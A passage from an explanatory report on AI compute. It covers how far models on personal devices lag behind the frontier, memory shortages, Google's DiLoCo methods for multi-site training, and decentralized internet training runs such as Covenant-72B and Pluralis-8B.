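| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Mac Studio with M4 Max, 128 gigabytes | 71.3% | 4.18 |

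Accuracy per watt, the share of correct answers divided by average power draw, rose 5.3-fold in two years. The researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Part of the improvement came from choosing a bigger machine, since the 2025 computer had more than five times the memory of the 2023 card. The researchers also limited models to 20 billion active parameters, which allowed gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, but excluded ordinary 70-billion-parameter models that would have fit on the 2024 card at 4 bits.

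The study's most prominent figure is higher, with local models able to handle 88.7% of the queries, but it assumes a perfect router that sends each query to whichever local model answers it best. A real router has to choose before the answers are available. Picking the best of many attempts also counts lucky guesses as successes. One of the study's smaller tests used questions with ten options. On such questions, twenty models guessing randomly and independently would give at least one correct answer 88% of the time. The 71.3% for a single model is a better guide to what an owner of such a Mac would have experienced.

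The two halves were also graded differently. For the ChatGPT prompts, a local model's answer passed if a language model rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The best local model passed on 88.9% of the chat prompts and 64.9% of the reasoning questions. On the hardest reasoning questions, the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.7% between 2023 and 2025. The main study also left out long conversations and work in which a model uses tools over many steps.

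A separate, smaller test covered phones. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3 4B at 4 bits answered 38% of a sample correctly and took 37 seconds per query. The same model on the M4 Max answered 44.5% correctly and took 3.5 seconds. But the phone drew only 9.5 watts and used about 350 joules per query, less than half as much as the Mac. A battery of 15 to 20 watt-hours would last for roughly 150 to 200 such queries. A phone can run a small model quite efficiently, but it doesn't have enough memory for the models that did best in the study.

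### The lag behind the frontier

Another way to judge local models is to ask how long ago the best model anywhere reached the same level. Epoch AI estimated this in 2025 for a single gaming GPU. The Nvidia RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. After setting aside room for the cache and other software, Epoch AI calculated that it could hold a 4-bit model of about 40 billion parameters. The best open-weight models within that size trailed the frontier by these averages:

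| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The lag was longest in people's preferences, which fits that warning. The calculation also allows for a conversation of only 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models produce 20,000 tokens for one answer, and the larger cache this requires would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

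Epoch AI's 2026 comparison found a shorter lag, four months, between the best closed models and the best open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open models are too large for a gaming GPU. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The four-month figure therefore measures how soon anyone with a server can run a model near the frontier, and is a poor guide to what personal devices can run.

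By contrast, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the gap for personal hardware was years. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of hardware, since an RTX 5090 costs more than many people's phone and laptop together and few people own one. The choice of test also matters a great deal. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, a model from August 2025, is small enough for some phones. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eleven months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored 70% in February 2024, so by that measure it was at least 17 months behind. A small model can learn to reason through a science problem but has less room to store facts.

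Newer evidence for laptops is less systematic. Raffel, in *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, points out that Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a MacBook Pro, scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. He adds that such indexes measure usefulness imperfectly. Alibaba began releasing its Qwen3.6 models in spring 2026, about seven months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. On Epoch AI's index, however, Sonnet 4.5 scores about the same as OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, so the lag behind the frontier was closer to a year.

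Even a high score can overstate what people can do with a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that no one used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about its release in January 2025. They think the large open models of summer 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for, but those models also need servers.

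This evidence suggests that models running on a good laptop or gaming GPU were roughly six months to a year behind the frontier on benchmarks, and further behind in demanding work. Models running on an ordinary phone could plausibly be years behind. The same lag in months also means a larger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster, as it seems to have done since early 2026.

### Dividing the work between device and server

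Running a model locally still has advantages that a better data center cannot provide. A model on the device works without a connection, and the owner's messages and photos never have to leave it. No provider can withdraw the model or raise its price. But misuse is harder to detect, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues note, because no provider sees the requests.

A personal device is faster than a server only for short outputs. A request to a server might spend 100 milliseconds on the network, but in the earlier example the server then takes 6 milliseconds per token while the phone takes 71. The server therefore catches up by the second token and is much faster for an answer of several paragraphs. Keyboard suggestions and spoken commands are better handled on the phone, where a very small model can respond before a message would reach the server and return.

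An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in many steps. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, argues that an agent that reads documents and runs searches all day could become expensive if every step needs a paid request. Running the agent locally moves the cost to hardware, electricity and maintenance. Mitchell also warns that companies that promote local AI, such as Intel, have a commercial interest in selling more capable PCs.

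For small models, the possible saving is tiny. If the phone in the example could run for 24 hours without overheating, it would produce about 1.2 million tokens. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a price of 13.8 cents per million output tokens for Qwen3 8B on servers in August 2025, so that output would have cost about 17 cents. Electricity to run the phone at 12 watts for the day might cost 5 cents.

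The savings are larger when a small model replaces a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million queries, sending easy ones to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B on servers. Routing queries correctly 80% of the time used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. They attribute most of the savings to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. A company can therefore get much of the same benefit, and probably more, by running the small models in its own data center and batching the requests.

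Shared servers may not always have enough capacity to meet demand. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, according to *The Epoch Brief*. If that continues, providers will have to raise prices or limit use, and spare capacity on personal devices will become more valuable.

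Phone makers have mostly settled on running some AI tasks on the device and others on servers. In 2025 Apple described its built-in language model as having about 3 billion parameters stored at 2 bits each, which takes less than a gigabyte. By June 2026, as Mitchell describes, outside developers could build features on Apple's local models, while more complex tasks went to Apple's own servers. The operating system, not the user, determines where each task runs, so its maker gains a good deal of control over that choice and over whose model is used.

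### Data centers and phones compete for memory

The growth of data centers has also made it more expensive to put larger models on phones. AI companies buy enormous quantities of memory at premium prices, under contracts that last several years. Manufacturers have moved production toward the types of memory that servers use, as GlobalData (2026) explains, which leaves less for phones and laptops.

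Apple, Google and Samsung raised the prices of their premium phones by roughly $100 in 2026. Google also cut the memory in its basic Pixel 11 Pro versions to 12 gigabytes, from 16 in the previous generation, so buyers paid more for a phone with less room for an AI model. Rising costs hurt cheap phones more, because an increase that a manufacturer can absorb on a $1,200 phone may exceed its entire profit on a $200 one. Memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026). Omdia expected sales of those phones to shrink and sales of more expensive ones to grow by 5.7%.

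Shipments of the main chips for phones were on course to fall by nearly 20% in 2026 as memory prices rose, and those prices were projected to keep rising through 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*). Fewer people will therefore replace their phones with models that can run AI well, and the new phones may have no more memory than the old ones.

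Better models can make up for some of this. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model that fit on it rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index's points have no natural unit, so doubling the score doesn't necessarily mean doubling intelligence. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only with many of its weights quantized to about 2 bits, which probably makes it worse than the full version. Still, the laptop became much more useful without more memory, because developers had trained better models for it in data centers.

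## Google's methods for training one model across several sites

An operator that can't get enough electricity in one place can build several data centers and train a single model across all of them. The main obstacle is communication, because ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients between all copies of the model at every step. Google researchers have developed DiLoCo, a family of methods that let the copies train separately for many steps between exchanges.

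### Power, neighbors and failures

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites projections that training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can generate. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Smaller sites can use the grid's spare capacity, which one 2025 estimate puts at 76 gigawatts across the US if the data centers agree to cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

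Local opposition also limits where companies can build. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against the data centers, though some were only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. Voters were angry about utility costs and pollution, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and Trapnell also reports concerns about water, noise and land.

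Splitting a training run only partly solves this problem. A site of 300 megawatts may be easier to place than one of several gigawatts, but it would still be 12 times the limit in those four Ohio communities. The operator would also have to win over more communities.

Hardware failures give operators a reason to synchronize chips less tightly, even at a single site. If chips failed at the same rate as in Meta's run on 16,384 chips, a synchronized run with a hundred times as many would stop about every two minutes.

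### How DiLoCo works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication", adapted federated averaging to language models. Each participant is a cluster of chips with fast internal links instead of a phone, and trains a full copy of the model. As in federated averaging, every site starts a round from the same parameters, θ, and trains on its own share of the data, in this case for *H* steps. DiLoCo combines the results differently. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to get its outer gradient, and a rule called the outer optimizer uses the average of these gradients to update the shared parameters.

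With *M* sites, where θ_m is what site *m* has after its local steps, the outer gradients and their average are

Δ_m = θ − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / *M*.

The simplest outer optimizer is θ_new = θ − ηΔ, where η is the outer learning rate. If η is 1, the new parameters are the average of the copies, as in federated averaging with equal amounts of data. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total *v* of earlier outer gradients, so the parameters keep moving in a direction that several rounds have favored:

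*v*_new = Δ + μ*v*

θ_new = θ − η(Δ + μ*v*_new)

The number μ determines how much of the earlier movement carries over.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Site A's data fit best at 16 and site B's at 8, so the best value for all the data is 12. Each local step moves a copy halfway to its own site's best value, and the sites exchange results after two steps. With η = 0.8 and μ = 0.25, the first two rounds are:

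| Round | Shared start | Site A's two steps | Site B's two steps | Outer gradients | Average Δ | *v*_new | New shared value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 8, 12 | 4, 6 | −12 and −6 | −9 | −9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 12.5, 14.25 | 8.5, 8.25 | −5.25 and 0.75 | −2.25 | −4.5 | 11.7 |

In the second round, the new value is 9 − 0.8 × (−2.25 − 0.25 × 4.5) = 11.7. Plain averaging would have given 9 after the first round and 11.25 after the second, so momentum brings the model slightly closer to 12. Without any exchange, site A's copy would have settled near 16 and site B's near 8. Momentum helps much more in language models, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly.

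The main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, eight copies of the model each took 64,000 more and exchanged results every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation and an exchange at every step reached 15.30. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

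Longer intervals between exchanges made the model only slightly worse. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%, and exchanging more often than every 500 steps helped little. Giving each site a different kind of text also made little difference by the end of training. But the largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B.

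In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training Llama 3 405B across several sites. To keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second when sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 0.7 when they exchanged them every 300.

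### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once at each exchange, so the link between sites is idle for most of the round and then overloaded. The sites also have to wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to address these problems.

The first is to divide the model into fragments of several layers each and exchange them at different times. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the link never carries more than half the model at once. The experiments used fragments of three layers, which reduced the peak traffic of a 24-layer model eightfold.

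The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives a step or more later, each site either combines it with its own newer version or replaces its own. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the researchers recommend at most five because longer delays save little more time. Finally, the sites send each number in the outer gradient using only 4 bits. They still add the numbers at full precision, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating.

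Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tested the full method, Streaming DiLoCo, on a model with a billion parameters, using two copies and 25 billion training tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes between the copies and reached a loss of 2.67, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes and reached 2.66. Communicating once every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using shorter numbers cut it by another factor of four. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take less than an hour instead of 109 hours.

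### The cost of adding copies

In these tests, training with two copies barely affected the model's quality, but using more copies made it worse. Charles and colleagues trained models of different sizes with one to eight copies, synchronizing them every 30 steps and keeping the total training data the same for each size. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than in ordinary training.

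| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. At 10 billion parameters, training with two copies was still slightly better than ordinary training, and training with four was 0.29% worse. Charles and colleagues did not test eight copies at that size.

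A percentage of loss is hard to interpret, so Epoch AI converted the penalty into computation. Going from one copy to eight costs about as much as training with 1.5 times less compute. To extend this to 10,000 copies, suppose that every eightfold increase multiplies the cost by 1.5 again. Since 10,000 is 8 multiplied by itself about 4.43 times, the cost is

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6.

A run with 10,000 copies would then need about six times as much computation as a centralized run to reach the same loss. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it could be far off in either direction.

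The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training puts the penalty for eight copies at about 1.9 times the computation for a model with 90 million parameters and 1.25 times for one with 2.4 billion. Extending these figures to 10,000 copies in the same way gives 17 times and 2.7 times. If the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow, it might be even smaller for a frontier model.

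The rule is also uncertain at 10,000 copies, because Charles and colleagues tried at most 8. They compared several formulas for how loss depends on the number of copies. The simple power law, which assumes a constant multiplier like Epoch AI's, was one of the worst at predicting results they had held back, and they leave the right formula as an open problem. Using many copies also leaves little data for each one. If 10,000 copies shared Llama's batch of 16 million tokens, each would get only 1,600 tokens per step. Larger batches would help, and DiLoCo tolerates them better than ordinary training does, but no one knows whether it tolerates batches large enough for 10,000 copies.

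One test in the 2023 experiments used 64 copies of the model. It took eight times as much data and computation as the test with 8 copies but lowered perplexity by less than 1%, though a model with 150 million parameters may have had little left to gain from more data. The evidence is much more favorable for a company with a handful of sites, which needs only a few copies and can train each on thousands of chips.

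### Training that continues when a site fails

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still holds up the others at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes the need for sites to wait for each other. Google announced the method in April 2026.

Each learner is a group of chips that trains its own copy of the model at its own pace. The learners send fragments of their parameters to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer waits only for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, then applies the outer optimizer and sends the updated fragment back. A learner that fails misses some updates, and after a long absence it copies the current state from a healthy learner.

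Most experiments used a minimum quorum of one learner, which keeps training from stalling but can produce a worse model. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average score on vision tasks was 37.6% when the system waited for all eight learners and 25.7% with a quorum of one. The researchers therefore added a grace window, a short extra wait that fits into the time the learners spend on their next steps. This raised the score to 37.0% without leaving any learner idle.

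Learners that have processed more text count for more in the average:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).

For example, suppose two learners have each taken 24 steps since the last exchange. One processed a million tokens per step, but the other had lost half its chips and processed half a million. Each learner's weight is its total tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions, so the weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 0.5 = 6. The damaged learner processed a third of the tokens but supplies only a fifth of the update, because steps based on less text are less reliable.

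Another problem with averaging many learners' outer gradients is that they point in almost perpendicular directions and partly cancel, so the average of 16 is only about a quarter as long as each one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which restores the usual length. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tasks from 52.7% to 54.5%.

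Google's researchers measured resilience by goodput, the percentage of a cluster's time spent on useful training. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. An elastic system can drop a failed group of chips and continue with the rest after a short pause.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
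| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One learner, no elasticity | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner with elasticity | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With sixteen learners, a failure interrupts only a sixteenth of the chips. In the largest case, each learner has 150,000 chips, and its goodput is close to the 88% achieved by a single elastic learner of that size.

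The assumed failure rate is harsh, nearly six times that of Meta's chips. At Meta's rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 400,000 do in the model, and at that frequency of failures a single elastic learner still achieves 70 to 80%. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the new method's 88% at 1.2 million chips with 27% for ordinary training without elasticity. This comparison also flatters the new method, because ordinary training reaches 58% with elasticity.

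Douillard, Rush and colleagues generated schedules of failures for clusters of millions of chips, then trained real models on thousands of chips while removing and restoring capacity according to the schedules. The goodput figures therefore come from simulation, as no one ran a job on millions of chips. The scores come from real models trained under the simulated failures.

Those models were about as good as ordinary ones. Models with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners, averaged 69.8% on text tasks, both without failures and with the failures of 1.2 million chips. Ordinary models averaged 70.1% without failures and 69.7% with them. Results on individual tests were more mixed after the models were trained further as assistants. Without failures, the eight-learner model scored 18.6% on a knowledge test and the ordinary model scored 21.4%, but on school mathematics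 problems the eight-learner model scored 35.4% and the ordinary model 23.8%. By the rule of six, pretraining one of these models took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the computation for Grok 4, so these results come from training far below frontier scale.

Google also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training went about as fast as with all the learners in one data center, because each exchange fit within a training step. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run with ordinary data parallelism would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

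### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

A company that can afford its own fiber may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run that uses ordinary data parallelism and synchronizes at every step. The design places data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the sites in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

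The run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The main question is whether the sites can exchange gradients quickly enough:

- With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each can take about 4.8 seconds.
- Epoch AI allows 5% of that time for communication, or about 250 milliseconds.
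- At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring.
- The gradients come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits at 16 bits each. A link of 6 × 10^15 bits per second sends them in a little over 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, so communication would add at most five days to the run. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the chips another $150 billion. If Streaming DiLoCo's 400-fold reduction in traffic held for such a large model, links with less than a tenth of MAREA's capacity would be enough.

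The design shows that distance alone doesn't rule out a very large run, but it depends on some generous assumptions. Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments to conclude that training would still be efficient with a batch 17 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. The specific power plants in the design probably could not supply all their spare capacity to data centers. An operator would also need permits in many states, more complicated software and a way to cope with broken links. If a future training method required more communication, the 23 smaller sites might not be able to adopt it, although a single large site could.

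For these reasons, Epoch AI expected companies to build the largest single sites they could and to split a training run across sites only when they had no better option. It thought they would prefer several sites once a run needed more than 10 gigawatts, with each site drawing between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

### What operators have built since

So far, companies have mostly built bigger single sites, as Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's site in Abilene drew 240 megawatts when Epoch AI published the design, and its capacity had more than tripled by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that SpaceXAI's site in Memphis will grow to 1,531 megawatts and hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, one site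 could hold that many during 2027, so even that run might not have to be split across sites.

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers. Patel took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across several sites. That is plausible, but fiber between data centers is also used to move data and serve users.

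The line between one site and several is also somewhat arbitrary. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have a common owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network joins them. A training run across two such buildings therefore counts as single-site, though its engineers may face some of the same problems as in a multi-site run.

Ownership of the machines hasn't widened much, even as companies spread them across more sites. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited in Transformer, argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their locations together. Many small sites still cost a great deal in total, and governments can see the construction needed to connect them with fiber. Even where other companies use some of an owner's chips, as Anthropic and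 the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2, a single developer normally directs each training run.

Google's test across four regions was just as centralized in this respect. Google chose the model and the data, ran the synchronizer, and could stop the learners at any time. But DiLoCo doesn't require a single owner, and its low bandwidth needs soon attracted groups that wanted to train models on machines belonging to many people.

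## Training runs over the public internet

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers took part at a time, each with eight H100s, and the company had approved all the participants. The servers repeatedly trained separately for 38 minutes, then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates as 8-bit numbers. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI considers it about as capable as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computation to train. Training over the internet may therefore not have reduced quality much.

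Prime Intellect then tried reinforcement learning, which suits dispersed machines better. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. In 2026, two other groups trained models from scratch over the internet and opened their runs to strangers.

### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

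*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and released in March 2026. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, enough to train a full copy of the model. In each round, the participants trained separately for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then combined their updates.

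An uncompressed update would contain 72 billion numbers of 32 bits each. At 110 megabits per second, the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assume, sending it would take almost six hours. Covenant AI used a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. At the end of a round, each peer does the following:

1. It computes its update, Δ, as in DiLoCo (old parameters minus new).
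2. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, *e*, after multiplying that by 0.95 so that old leftovers fade.
3. It divides the total into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block, ignoring their signs.
4. It rounds these to 2 bits each and sends them.
5. It saves the difference between the total and what it sent.

In symbols, where Top-k picks the largest numbers and *Q* rounds them,

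sent = *Q*(Top-k(0.95*e* + Δ))

*e*_new = 0.95*e* + Δ − sent.

Saving the unsent part is called error feedback. Suppose a model has three parameters and a peer may send only one number per round. Leaving out the rounding and the fading, four rounds might go like this:

| Round | New changes | With leftovers added | Sent | Saved for later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 5 for the first | 0, 3, 1 |
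| 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 6, 2 | 6 for the second | 4, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 3 | 5 for the first | 0, 1, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 for the third | 1, 2, 0 |

The third parameter changes by only 1 each round, so the peer would never have sent anything for it without error feedback, which adds up the small changes until they are large enough to send.

A peer sends 64 numbers from each block of 4,096, using 12 bits for each number's position in the block and 2 bits for its value. Each block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a compression factor of 146.

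Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange averaged 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They assume download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second, but this doesn't fit the other figures. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed takes ten minutes. The times would roughly match if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. At the stated speeds, the chips would have been computing only about 60% of the time.

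### Checking and paying strangers

INTELLECT-1's organizers knew who was taking part. Covenant-72B was permissionless, meaning anyone with the required hardware could join without approval, so the system had to detect faulty and dishonest work. It also had to pay participants, since few would lend the required eight B200s for free. Renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

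Covenant AI coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. A program called a validator scored participants' updates using a system named Gauntlet. Gauntlet's main test measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying one participant's update, and a useful update lowers the loss.

A peer could pass this test by copying someone else's update, so Gauntlet also assigns each peer its own text and compares how much the update lowers the loss on that text and on other text. Honest training should lower the loss more on the assigned text, for example by 0.03 rather than 0.02, because a model improves most on text it has just seen. If the update helps more on the other text, the peer probably did not train on its own share, and it gets a negative score.

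Testing every update this way would take a lot of computation, so the validator tests only some peers each round and keeps a running ranking. It also runs quicker checks on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date. Unusually large updates are scaled down before averaging so that no single peer dominates the result.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The surplus let another peer quickly replace one that dropped out. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. Participation was still lower than planned, and Covenant AI had to extend the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

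Some parts of the system remained centralized. The peers exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, and Covenant AI chose the model and the data. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, claiming that co-founder Jacob Steeves held authority over the network and that its decentralization was a lie, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports. Other participants then restarted Covenant AI's projects from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

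### Covenant-72B's results

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with K2, from the open-research group LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, two centrally trained models of similar size. The training FLOP in the table come from the rule of six, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
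| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

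Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B on the first two tests and somewhat worse on the others, with a little over half the computation. This doesn't mean that training over the internet is more efficient, because Covenant AI also used a newer, better-filtered text collection, and Patel and Han's experiments showed how much computation better data can save. Covenant AI also ended the training with 14 billion tokens of selected material, over a quarter of it instructions with answers, which probably helped on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. To measure how much they lost by training over the internet, they would have to train the same model on the same data in one data center.

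LLaMA-2-70B came out in July 2023, so Covenant-72B matched a model that was more than two and a half years old. Meta had trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 with 80 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) writes that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. He notes that it was trained on about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

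### How Pluralis-8B fit on gaming GPUs

Covenant AI's method needs peers that can hold the whole model. Pluralis Research wanted to use smaller machines. Its model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters, and training a full copy at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 138 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming GPU has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Pluralis therefore used pipeline parallelism, with a system called Agora that Avraham and colleagues built for machines with ordinary internet connections. The run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens.

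Agora divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, and outside contributors could join the five in between, where a machine held four layers, or about 900 million parameters. Each stage had 8 to 16 machines with copies of the same layers. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, moved the text through the stages:

1. A trainer sends a text of 4,096 tokens to a machine in the first stage, which returns its intermediate results.
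2. The trainer passes these to a machine in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss.
3. The trainer goes back through the same machines in reverse order, and each computes gradients for its own layers.
4. After the machines in a stage have together processed 2,048 texts, each applies the gradients it has collected. This took about 50 seconds.

Each trainer handles only one text at a time, so Pluralis ran 745 of them to keep the GPUs busy.

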